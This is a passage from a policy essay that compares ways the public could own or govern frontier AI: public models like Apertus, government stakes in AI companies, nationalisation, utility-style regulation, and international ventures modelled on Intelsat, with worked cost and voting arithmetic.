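The effect on trust is harder to measure. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for public AI infrastructure, argues that public developers could work out careful practices that lawmakers then require of everyone. Apertus makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody can train a useful model while respecting website owners' refusals. But a company could cite Apertus's exam scores as evidence that respecting those refusals makes models worse. Teo accepts that fully open developers probably have to give up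 some data and that this affects performance.

The most convincing benefit of a public model seems to be that it gives the government a fallback. During the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5, any public service that relied on it needed a substitute. Suppose the outage cost an agency $1 million a day, and a public model could do 60% of the work. The agency would lose $7.2 million instead of $18 million. A government with a fallback could also suspend a dangerous private model with less disruption to its own services, which makes its threat to do so more credible.

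A public option does not otherwise slow private companies down. A public model good enough to take their customers would be one more rival, which would raise *m*, the reward for releasing a month early.

### What counts as public

State funding alone does not satisfy the Public AI Network. It sets three tests, which Apertus passes to different degrees.

- **Public access** means that everyone can use the system free or at cost. Apertus passes easily, since it has a free chat service and free weights.
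- **Public accountability** means that the public has ultimate control. Swiss voters can influence the universities' funding, but researchers decide what goes into the model. Publishing the charter lets people criticise those decisions without giving them a vote.
- **Permanent public goods** need lasting funds and protection from private enclosure. Nobody can withdraw the copies of Apertus already in circulation, but its Apache licence lets a company build a closed product on top and share nothing back. The next version also depends on the next budget.

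OpenAI's free version of ChatGPT also offers wide access, but the company can change or withdraw it at any time. The second and third tests are meant to capture roughly this difference.

### An Airbus for AI

No middle-sized country can easily pay for a frontier model alone. In a 2025 policy brief, Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle propose that several countries build one together, in a public-private laboratory with open infrastructure. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) lists Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea among the places that spend public money on AI separately but have little influence at the frontier. Public AI is helping to develop the proposal and runs the international service for Apertus, so it has a stake in the idea.

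The comparison is with Airbus, which France and Germany set up because no European company could match Boeing. Airbus is now the world's largest aerospace manufacturer, which is good evidence that governments can jointly create a serious competitor. But it took more than 30 years to overtake Boeing in annual deliveries, and an AI model can seem outdated within a year. Airbus is also a listed company that profits from selling more aircraft. A similar AI laboratory could reduce dependence on American suppliers and still have strong commercial reasons to release models early.

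### What it would cost

Sanders and colleagues suggested in March 2024 that an American public AI agency should be about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion a year. That would have given it far more staff than OpenAI, which had fewer than 800 employees at the time. They also cited Taiwan, which had spent more than $7 million on its own language model.

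Anthropic spent about $50 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the agency's annual budget would last 33 days. Anthropic's spending over those six months was also about 200 times the $45 million estimate for Apertus's chips.

Computing power gives a similar picture. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of training data. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and has now trained on about 17 trillion tokens:

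6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ calculations

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. By these estimates, training Apertus took about a third as much computation as GPT-4 and a seventieth as much as Grok 4.

A coalition of ten countries paying $1.65 billion each would have $16.5 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's annual rate in early 2026. But Anthropic has committed to payments more than four times as large for the next year, so the ten governments would have to increase their contributions very quickly to keep up.

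How close a public model needs to be to the frontier depends on its purpose. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Translating migration files or searching parliamentary records, as journalists at the Basel news site Bajour do with Apertus, doesn't require the best model. A fallback can also be acceptable if it is worse than the model it replaces, provided that staff have tested it on their own work beforehand. But a public model does need to be close to the frontier to restrain the price of difficult programming work or to support research into dangers that only the most capable models pose.

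### Procurement, politics and demand

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, recommends hiring "mission-driven" public staff who would cost less than contractors. Lockwood, who worked on government supercomputing, replies that AI specialists can earn far more in industry and that training them will only help them leave. He also thinks the paper underestimates how much American public computing already depends on private partners, and calls it impractical for the government to duplicate frontier models for safety research.

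The objection about pay is strong for a frontier laboratory but weaker for a project like Apertus, which professors and students built as part of their research. Working with companies, as Lockwood recommends, is much cheaper than competing with them, but it leaves public researchers dependent on access that a company can withdraw, as the UK's AI Security Institute found in June.

Public projects can also be slow. Sanders and colleagues admit that the Webb space telescope arrived decades late and billions over budget. They answer that private projects fail too, and a government can persist through setbacks that would make a company give up. Persistence is less valuable for a model that rivals will overtake within months than for a telescope. Apertus avoided one source of delay by using a computer that Switzerland already owned. Other researchers also want to use that computer, and Oleg Lavrovsky,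 the head of the Apertus community, acknowledges that the project's large share of it is controversial.

Political control of content worries people more. A minister who funds a chatbot may want it to flatter the government, and a state can write its political aims into technical tests, as China does in its filing rules. Sanders and colleagues want democratic institutions acting in good faith to run the agency, so that it doesn't change direction with every election, but that is more a hope than a safeguard. Lockwood finds it absurd to expect anything the government makes to be free of powerful people's influence.

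Apertus has two better protections. Universities run it, so ministers don't control it directly, and anyone can inspect how the team taught it values. For the smaller version, the team used another AI model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, to give feedback on how well its answers followed the charter. Using Apertus's own feedback instead produced answers closer to the charter but lowered its mathematics performance by about 3%, so the team chose Qwen. Some Swiss citizens might dislike having a Chinese company's model help to judge Swiss values, but they can at least find out about it. If a future government ruined Apertus, users could keep running the old version.

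Low demand may be the most immediate problem. Apertus has passed four million downloads, but automated systems can download the same file many times, and Lavrovsky knows of only about 70 outside deployments. Having few users also makes the model harder to improve, because the team gets less of the feedback that commercial developers learn a lot from. In September 2026 the team arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss privacy company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Governments could create demand by using the model themselves, as Ticino does, but they should avoid forcing it on offices where it works badly, since that would hide the weakness and make the service worse.

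### Open access and control

Sanders and colleagues want the public to help decide how to license AI for sensitive work such as policing and medicine. An agency could enforce those decisions on a hosted service, but not after releasing the weights under Apache 2.0, because a police force that was refused a licence could run its own copy.

The Apertus team asks people to accept an acceptable-use policy before they download the model. Before releasing version 1.5, it also tested by hand whether the model would help with weapons or cyberattacks. But the team can't stop someone from passing the file on, and it can't see what most users do with it. Releasing the model still seems a reasonable risk, because it trails free alternatives from Alibaba and withholding it would deny an attacker very little.

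A public laboratory that caught up with the frontier would face a harder choice about whether to publish its model's weights. If the model could find software flaws as well as Claude Mythos, publishing the weights would give every attacker the ability that Anthropic limited to vetted customers. If the laboratory kept the weights private, it would have to guard them as a commercial seller does and give up some of the openness that made the public model worth having.

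## Public ownership of existing AI companies

In 2026, an American senator, several writers and OpenAI proposed that the public own part or all of existing AI companies. Switzerland, by contrast, built a public model and left private AI companies as they were. People call many of the 2026 plans nationalisation, which can mean a share of the profits, a say in decisions, or full ownership. A government can own a large part of an AI company without weakening the company's incentive to sell its products.

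### Profits, votes and full ownership

Suppose the government holds a fraction *g* of a company's shares, without votes. The private shareholders then receive only (1 − *g*) of the money *m* from releasing a model a month early, but they also bear only (1 − *g*) of the company's expected losses. They prefer early release if

(1 − *g*) · *m* > (1 − *g*) · *p* · *s* · *H*

The (1 − *g*) cancels, leaving the original inequality. In the invented example, early release earns $1 billion and costs the company $0.25 billion, so the company releases early whether the government holds 5% or 50%. A founder who fears personal disgrace might behave differently, because the public stake reduces the founder's gain but not the disgrace.

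Public directors' votes can change the release decision. In the example, early release adds $5 billion of expected harm, so a public director who counts all of it votes to wait unless users gain more than $4 billion from earlier access. A government can also have influence without receiving any of the profits by holding a golden share, which lets it veto certain decisions.

Full ownership removes private shareholders, but the managers then take instructions from a government. Sweden tells its state alcohol shops not to seek growth, while China's state tobacco company still sells cigarettes in enormous numbers. State ownership would reduce the pressure to sell on an AI developer only if the government gave it instructions like Sweden's and did not later change them to raise revenue or get ahead of a rival country.

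| | Who gets the profit | Who decides on a release | Incentive to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Private shareholders and the public | The company | Almost unchanged |
| Public votes or a golden share | Depends on the size of the stake | The company, unless public directors or a veto stop it | Unchanged for investors, but public directors can resist it |
| Full ownership | The state | Managers chosen by the state | Depends on the state's instructions |

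### Senator Sanders's half share

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to have both a share of the profits and shareholder votes at the largest AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on these companies, payable in shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that the companies would have to issue new shares to pay it. A company with 100 shares would give the Treasury another 100, so an investor who held 10 of the original shares would go from owning 10% to 5%. The company would owe the same proportion of any shares it issued later.

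The tax would reach well beyond the frontier developers, applying to any company with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, which is very little time for a company like Google, whose AI models are built into its search engine.

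A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from names supplied by Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, reserves one seat for an expert in AI safety. The commission would also choose as many directors for each company as private shareholders do, according to Latitude Media. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even against the company's financial interests. Shareholders couldn't sue them for doing so.

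This checks the incentive to sell, but only loosely, because the bill doesn't rank the five goals. A director could vote to delay a model because it was unsafe, or to release it because the company needed money to stay solvent.

The payments to citizens would work against public control of the companies. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. Because the fund would hold shares, it would need to sell some or collect dividends to make the payments. Selling 5% of its holdings every year would reduce a 50% stake to about 30% after ten years. If the fund relied on dividends instead, every household's payment would depend on the companies' profits, and voters would notice when a delayed model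 made the payment smaller.

The senator's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would pay nothing for the shares, but if their value halved, the payments would halve too. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

### OpenAI's 5 percent offer

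In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but the proposal does not include voting rights. In 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested donating shares to the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*.

In July, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report on the terms of the offer. OpenAI and other leading developers would each give 5% of their shares to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends. OpenAI's 5% was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. If the fund paid out 5% a year, each American would get about $6 a year from OpenAI's shares. Shares from other companies would add to that, but the offer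 would still improve OpenAI's relations with the government more than it would raise household incomes.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* similarly argues that close ties to the government could protect OpenAI from regulation. Anthropic stayed out of the talks, according to Latitude Media, although it had earlier suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. OpenAI and the government had not agreed on any terms by the summer, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

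### A regulator with shares to protect

President Trump described a voluntary, passive stake, much like the roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel that the government took in August 2025. The government couldn't vote as a passive shareholder, but it would still regulate the companies it partly owned. Latitude Media gives electricity as an example of this conflict of interest. Federal regulators have been deciding how quickly large data centres may connect to the grid and how much of the cost of upgrading it they must pay. A government that owned AI shares would have a financial reason to connect data centres quickly and leave other customers with more of the bill. It would have a similar reason to hesitate before suspending a model.

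The government already has some of this motive, because it taxes company profits at 21%. If it also owned a fraction *g* of what was left, its total claim on each dollar of profit would be

0.21 + 0.79*g*

A 5% stake raises the government's claim on each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25 cents, whereas a 50% stake raises it to more than 60 cents. By this measure, OpenAI's offer would barely change the government's interests. But the stake could matter more than this measure suggests, because a company that is losing money pays little profit tax while its shares can still be worth a great deal. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, a 5% stake bought at the March valuation would lose about $8.5 billion, and the loss would be widely reported.

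Foreign governments already own shares in AI developers, and they behave like other investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor co-founded by the state fund Mubadala, had a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic after Anthropic's first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, and its directors noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. Singapore's state fund GIC helps Anthropic meet business leaders and expand abroad, according to UA.News' *Сінгапурський фонд GIC має намір зберегти інвестиції в ШІ-компанію Anthropic*.

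A wealth fund could reduce the conflict by selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of assets. Citizens would then gain less if the AI companies did extremely well, and sharing in those gains was the main reason for giving citizens AI shares. OpenAI's proposal mentions diversified assets.

A government with a large stake may also want to rescue a failing company. The Decoder compares this to the 2008 bank bailouts. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still fund one with other money.

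### Control through many smaller powers

Some AI governance researchers expect the American government to gain control of AI companies gradually, a process they call soft nationalisation. As security worries grew, officials might place inspectors inside the companies, require security clearances for researchers, approve large customers, ration computing power and take seats on boards. Private investors would still own the companies. These researchers think a full takeover is unlikely because the companies are expensive, Google's and Meta's AI work is entangled with their other businesses, and the government could get most of what it wants from the smaller powers.

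Events in 2026 fit this account fairly well. Officials used export law to shut down two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. They also help review applicants for the top tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. In other industries, the government had taken shares, warrants or golden shares in about 20 private companies by June, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026).

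Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, goes further and argues that the nationalisation of AI has already begun, but this stretches the meaning of nationalisation. American nuclear regulators station inspectors at privately owned power plants, and nobody regards those plants as state property. The paper is more useful as a warning that officials can acquire powers over AI companies one by one without Congress ever deciding how they should use them together.

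Most of these powers restrict whom a company may serve, but the company still has an incentive to sell as much as possible to everyone else. A large defence contract would give it another reason to hurry.

### What a contract cannot specify

Officials who can already inspect, license and contract with a company need another reason to own it. The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny offered one in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), using prisons as their main example. A government's contract for a service can't describe every aspect of quality. The manager may later find a way to improve the service, or a way to cut costs that also does damage.

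A private owner controls the business, so he can cut costs without the government's approval and keep the whole saving. To be paid for an improvement, he has to bargain with the government, and the model assumes that they split its value equally. A public manager needs the government's approval for both cost cuts and improvements, and the government rejects cuts that do more damage than they save. The government can also replace the manager and still use part of his idea, so he receives only a fraction λ of half the value.

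Suppose a cut to safety work saves $100 million and causes $300 million of expected harm. An improvement is worth $100 million but would cost the manager $40 million in effort. The private owner makes the cut, and also the improvement, because half its value is $50 million:

(100 − 300) + (100 − 40) = −$140 million

With λ at 0.5, the public manager would get only $25 million for the improvement, so does not make it. The government also blocks the cut, so the total is zero and public ownership is better. If the cut caused only $120 million of harm, private ownership would be better by $40 million.

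The state should own the service when hidden cost-cutting is very damaging and new ideas matter little. AI safety work clearly meets the first condition. A contract can require 1,000 hours of jailbreak testing, but it can't require testers to be curious about an unexpected result, and a judge would struggle to tell whether they had tried. A developer in a hurry can move its best researchers from safety to the next product and still complete all 1,000 hours.

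AI fails the second condition just as clearly, because new ideas matter a great deal, including ideas about safety. For example, Anthropic's more precise classifiers reduced needless refusals. The theory therefore supports public control of safety decisions more strongly than it supports public management of all research.

The model also assumes that the government is the customer and wants what is best for society. Most AI customers are private, and their contracts don't protect outsiders who might be harmed, which makes hidden cuts more worrying. The assumption about the government's aims is harder to defend, because a government determined to stay ahead of China might itself approve such cuts. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny recognised that governments may have other aims, and thought that political patronage weakened the case for state ownership while corrupt contracting strengthened it.

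### When the government owned the nuclear fuel

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the United States government title to all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held it. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to run reactors under licence, but the government kept title to the fuel.

Commonwealth Edison, a Chicago power company, began operating its Dresden reactor commercially in 1960. It owned the plant and kept the revenue from the electricity, but it had to lease the enriched uranium from the government. Leaseholders generally paid an annual charge of roughly 4% to 5% of the fuel's value, plus the price of any uranium they used up or lost. The used fuel went back to the government, which paid for the plutonium the reactor had made.

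When the US government owned the country's nuclear fuel, it supplied that fuel willingly. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted nuclear power to grow, and in 1955 it offered to waive the fuel charge for up to seven years for companies that built demonstration reactors. It also regulated the reactors' safety. Congress divided the commission in 1974, partly because the same agency was both promoting and regulating the industry. A government that held shares in AI companies and licensed their models would have the same conflict.

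In August 1964 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear fuel, and the government's leases of fuel for power reactors ended over the next decade. Companies still needed licences and had to account for their fuel. By then Congress evidently thought that licensing could protect the fuel without government ownership.

An inspector checks for missing uranium with simple arithmetic:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = missing material

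A factory that starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg, ships 250 kg and finishes with 440 kg is missing 10 kg, but nobody can tell from these figures where it went. In 1965 the commission found that a fuel factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania, couldn't account for about 90 kg of highly enriched uranium. The company had to pay for it, but investigators never established how much had disappeared into pipes and waste, or whether anyone had stolen the rest.

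The same stocktake would not detect the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. The company would have to detect the copying in its access records or network traffic. Uranium production was also easier to control, because enrichment needed enormous plants and the government owned all of them, whereas a government that took ownership of Claude's weights would not own the next model from Google or DeepSeek.

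Chips are a better match for uranium, because inspectors can count them and each chip can be in only one place. A government could lease chips to licensed developers and take them back from those who broke the rules. It would first have to buy or requisition a vast number of privately owned chips, and it still couldn't recall models that developers had already copied elsewhere.

### National laboratories and computing utilities

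In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose full public ownership of both companies, but only after they fail financially. The research teams would become national laboratories, funded and overseen by Congress. Public bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Staff would move to civil-service pay, and investors would get no generous payout.

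This plan would do more than the others to weaken the incentive to sell. A laboratory funded by an annual budget gains nothing directly from releasing a model a month earlier. Schneier and Sanders also want to end duplicate training runs and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence.

But the companies have not failed. Anthropic was valued at nearly $1.8 trillion on its first day of trading. If they collapse, much of the race that worried critics will already have happened. Schneier and Sanders expect them to fail partly because open and Chinese models are only a few months behind, and an American takeover would not slow those down. The budget would also be a problem, since Congress oversees about $200 billion a year of research and development, and Anthropic's computing commitments for the next 12 months would use more than a third of that.

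Running data centres as utilities usually means that a regulator sets prices from costs:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (rate of return × value of assets)

Suppose a computing utility has $10 billion of assets, an allowed return of 9%, $3 billion of yearly running costs and $2 billion of yearly depreciation. It may collect $5.9 billion a year. If it expects to process a quadrillion tokens a year, the price is $5.90 per million.

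The utility would still earn more by selling extra tokens before the next price review. Some American states remove this incentive for electricity companies through decoupling, in which the regulator adjusts later prices to bring revenue back to the allowed amount. If customers bought 10% more tokens than expected, the utility would have to return the extra $590 million, minus any added costs. Few other tools directly remove a private company's gain from higher sales.

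In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that regulated companies tend to build too much when their allowed return is higher than their cost of capital. If a computing utility earned 9% on capital that cost it 7%, each unnecessary $1 billion data centre would earn it $20 million a year above the cost of that capital.

Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* uses the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power company that the federal government created in 1933, as its model. Gioino notes that only about 10% of rural Americans had electricity in the 1930s, because private companies found them unprofitable to serve. The authority's job was to get more electricity to more people, so it is a good model for a government that wants cheap AI in poor regions but a strange one for a government that wants fewer or later releases.

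### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The usual reason for regulating a utility's prices is that it is a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. If *C* is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, then for any split of the market

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that training an AI model is expensive while answering another question is cheap, so a second company building its own model repeats most of the expense. They also argue that a popular model collects more data from its users, which may help it improve and attract more users.

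In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They compare a training cost of about $1 billion for GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for serving OpenAI's customers and more than $10 billion of revenue. They also cite estimates that the training cost of a given ability halves every eight months, so a competitor could match a $1 billion model for $125 million two years later. And they think user data matters less now that developers improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

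More recent accounts weaken the first of these points. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly three times as much on other computing as on serving customers. Some of that other computing was for general research, so the comparison is rough, but a merger of two such companies could clearly avoid a lot of duplicate spending. Frontier AI may therefore pass the technical test for a natural monopoly.

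That still wouldn't make price regulation sensible. Several companies compete hard at the frontier, and cheap open models follow close behind. Goldstein and Salib compare OpenAI's o3, at $10 per million input tokens, with GPT-5, a better model that cost $1.25 when it came out in August 2025. If a regulator had taken a year to set o3's price, most customers would have stopped using the model before the regulator finished.

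Data centres don't fit the theory especially well either. A second set of power lines along the same street wastes money, but once one data centre is full, a rival can often build the next one just as cheaply. The better argument for regulating them is that a few cloud companies and chip suppliers have a lot of market power, which Goldstein and Salib leave out of their analysis.

### Compensation, staff and state power

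If the US government seized the companies, the Constitution would require it to pay their owners fair compensation. HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny* put Anthropic's value at $1.6 trillion in December. Adding OpenAI at its March valuation brings the total to about $2.45 trillion, and borrowing that much at 4% would cost $98 billion a year in interest. The Sanders bill calls the transfer a tax to try to avoid the need for compensation. Shareholders would certainly ask a court to treat a tax of half the company as a seizure.

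The Cato Institute objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources they already owned. Senator Sanders answers that AI companies trained their models on the work of millions of people without paying them. That is a good argument for paying the public something, but it doesn't explain why the public should get half the shares.

Ball writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies. He doubts that a government project could employ them, or that taxpayers would accept paying for the data centres. The Manhattan Project employed many foreign-born scientists, including Enrico Fermi, but American security clearances now go mostly to citizens. The staffing objection is strong against turning Anthropic into a weapons laboratory but much weaker against a public stake in the company,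 because the researchers would keep their private employer.

Ball also worries about losing global capital. An investor who expected to own a fifth of a new company would own a tenth once it reached $200 million in sales and paid the Sanders tax, so some investors would put their money elsewhere. People who want slower progress may welcome the loss of investment, but it would also slow American companies trying to be careful, without slowing foreign competitors.

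In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes even small public stakes in AI companies. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that if the government held shares, officials would start to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. The American Action Forum adds that the Sanders commission would place directors with the same goals on the boards of competing companies, which US antitrust law normally restricts.

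The effect on competition is also one of the few ways public ownership could slow the race. Suppose a company earns $1 billion by releasing early, and $600 million of that comes from rivals' customers. An owner with equal shares in all the companies gains nothing when customers move between them, so only the other $400 million gives it a reason to release early. The same owner would have less reason to let the companies undercut each other's prices, and users would pay more.

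In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that a technology this dangerous can't be left to oligarchs. The most serious objection is that nationalization would give the state too much power. A private company can at least refuse the government, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but the managers of a state-owned Anthropic could hardly have done so.

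Kalash would keep any public stake in a separate fund with no or very limited voting rights, and leave safety rules to independent regulators. This would make it harder for a president to use the shares against critics or to influence what a model writes. It would also remove the public votes that could stop an early release, so the company would keep selling as before while the public collected a dividend.

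## One shared developer with licensed national distributors

A government that took over Anthropic and OpenAI would control systems that people use worldwide. Several researchers have proposed that a group of countries share that control by setting up one frontier developer. The developer would train the most capable models, and either it or a licensed distributor in each country would serve them. Nobody has tried this with AI, so the evidence comes from detailed proposals and from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network.

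### The allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries. His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies help to pay for an American-led project and private contractors do the work. He admits that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

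The partnership would begin by promising to buy the next generation of AI chips, since other customers would already have ordered the current one. It would install the chips in the United States, where American security agencies would guard them, and train a frontier model with private developers as partners. When newer chips arrived, it could sell the old ones to licensed organisations in the member countries.

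Belfield would have chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. He wouldn't ban private companies from training frontier models, but a company that wanted to work on the largest ones would have to join the partnership to get the chips. He expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or leave. He would still let the companies profit because he doubts that they would cooperate willingly otherwise.

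Belfield also thought that sharing the cost would attract the United States, because he expected a frontier data centre to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030. Private investors have since shown that they will pay on that scale. Anthropic alone has commitments of about $895 billion over two decades, so the United States needs its allies' money less than Belfield supposed. It still needs their manufacturers, above all TSMC, which makes chips in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

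### Two ways to supply the model

Suppose Portugal joined. Under Belfield's first option, the engineer in Lisbon would send her requests directly to the partnership's servers. Under the second, the partnership would send the weights to a licensed Portuguese company or public agency, which could adapt the model to local needs and serve it to her from computers in Portugal.

| | Hosted access from the partnership | Transfer to national licensees |
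|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The partnership | The partnership and every licensee |
| Who can suspend a user | The partnership | The licensee |
| Who can adapt the model | The partnership | The licensee, within its licence |
| If Washington cuts a country off | Service stops at once | Service can continue with the existing model |

Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under international inspection. Inspectors would check that licensees did not copy the model or retrain it to do something dangerous. But the partnership would have less leverage over licensees than a uranium supplier has over power stations, which have to keep ordering fuel. A licensee could keep using the same model and would need the partnership again only when it wanted a better one.

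Extra copies also make theft more likely. If the partnership had one site with a 2% chance of losing the weights each year, ten licensees with the same independent risk would raise the total to

1 − 0.98¹¹ = 20%

To get back to 2%, each of the 11 sites would have to be about 11 times as secure. A real thief would also look for the weakest site, so the partnership's excellent security would not make up for one careless licensee.

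The June 2026 order on Fable 5, which also cut off users in allied countries, shows why a country might still want its own copy of the model. A Portuguese licensee with its own weights and chips could have kept operating. Hosted access is better for keeping control of the model, but it requires allies to trust that Washington won't cut them off again.

### Intelsat

Intelsat offers a compromise. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a Forethought study by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recounts the organization's history. The study concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

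In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the satellites, with COMSAT as manager. Each government took part through a national signatory, often its telephone authority. Signatories invested capital, paid for the capacity they used and received a return on their investment.

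Countries also had the right to run their own earth stations, so a caller in London dealt with the British Post Office, which ran the station, and never with Intelsat. The Post Office acted as a national distributor, but its station could not work without Intelsat's satellites. An AI partnership could similarly keep the model weights itself and have a Portuguese distributor handle accounts, identity checks and billing. Portugal would have more say over who got access, though the US government could still cut off the whole country.

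Votes in Intelsat depended on use, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. On 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it.

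The United States got a quick agreement by accepting that its position would weaken later. The system reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Permanent rules took effect in 1973 and capped the US vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and by 1979 COMSAT no longer managed it.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. Then domestic and regional satellites took some of its business, and fibre-optic cables took most of its telephone calls between fixed points. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to give poor countries the same cuts. Rich members lost interest in supporting this arrangement, especially after the Cold War, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

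Intelsat is good evidence that allies can build a valuable commercial technology together, but poor evidence that they would limit its use, because its founders wanted as many countries as possible to connect. It also tied votes to use, which gave members that wanted more influence a reason to buy more. An AI partnership that copied this rule would give the most votes to the governments whose citizens used the model most.

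### A draft treaty

MacAskill later drafted a rough treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and ban larger training runs elsewhere in their territory without the project's approval.

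Other countries could buy shares and join. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would still get hosted access and some of the profits. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members. This trade ban is the main defence against supply outside the permitted channel, but it would work badly against a country that could make its own chips.

MacAskill ties votes to shares instead of use. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. A simple majority could settle ordinary matters, so the United States could decide those alone. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

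The second condition matters more than it seems to. Companies could buy shares but couldn't vote them. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American share of the votes would be at least

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

The United States would then have two-thirds on its own. A requirement that six of the nine founders agree would be the only thing stopping it from deploying a model against its allies' wishes, and MacAskill's treaty text omits that requirement. He expects many of his details to be wrong, and the omission would be easy to fix.

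A commenter on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, the forum edition of the earlier study, thought a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading. The treaty would address this by encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible". The servers would still need the unlocked weights to answer the public, so the method would protect stored copies better than running ones.

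### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to ordinary companies and spreading their shares around the world. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could invest. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several.

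He prefers this model when time is short mainly because most of it already exists. A treaty organisation might take years to negotiate and would need enormous sums from governments, whereas companies already have staff, investors and a body of law that courts know how to apply. The companies' owners would also resist a plan that took frontier development away from them, but they have good reason to welcome more buyers for their shares.

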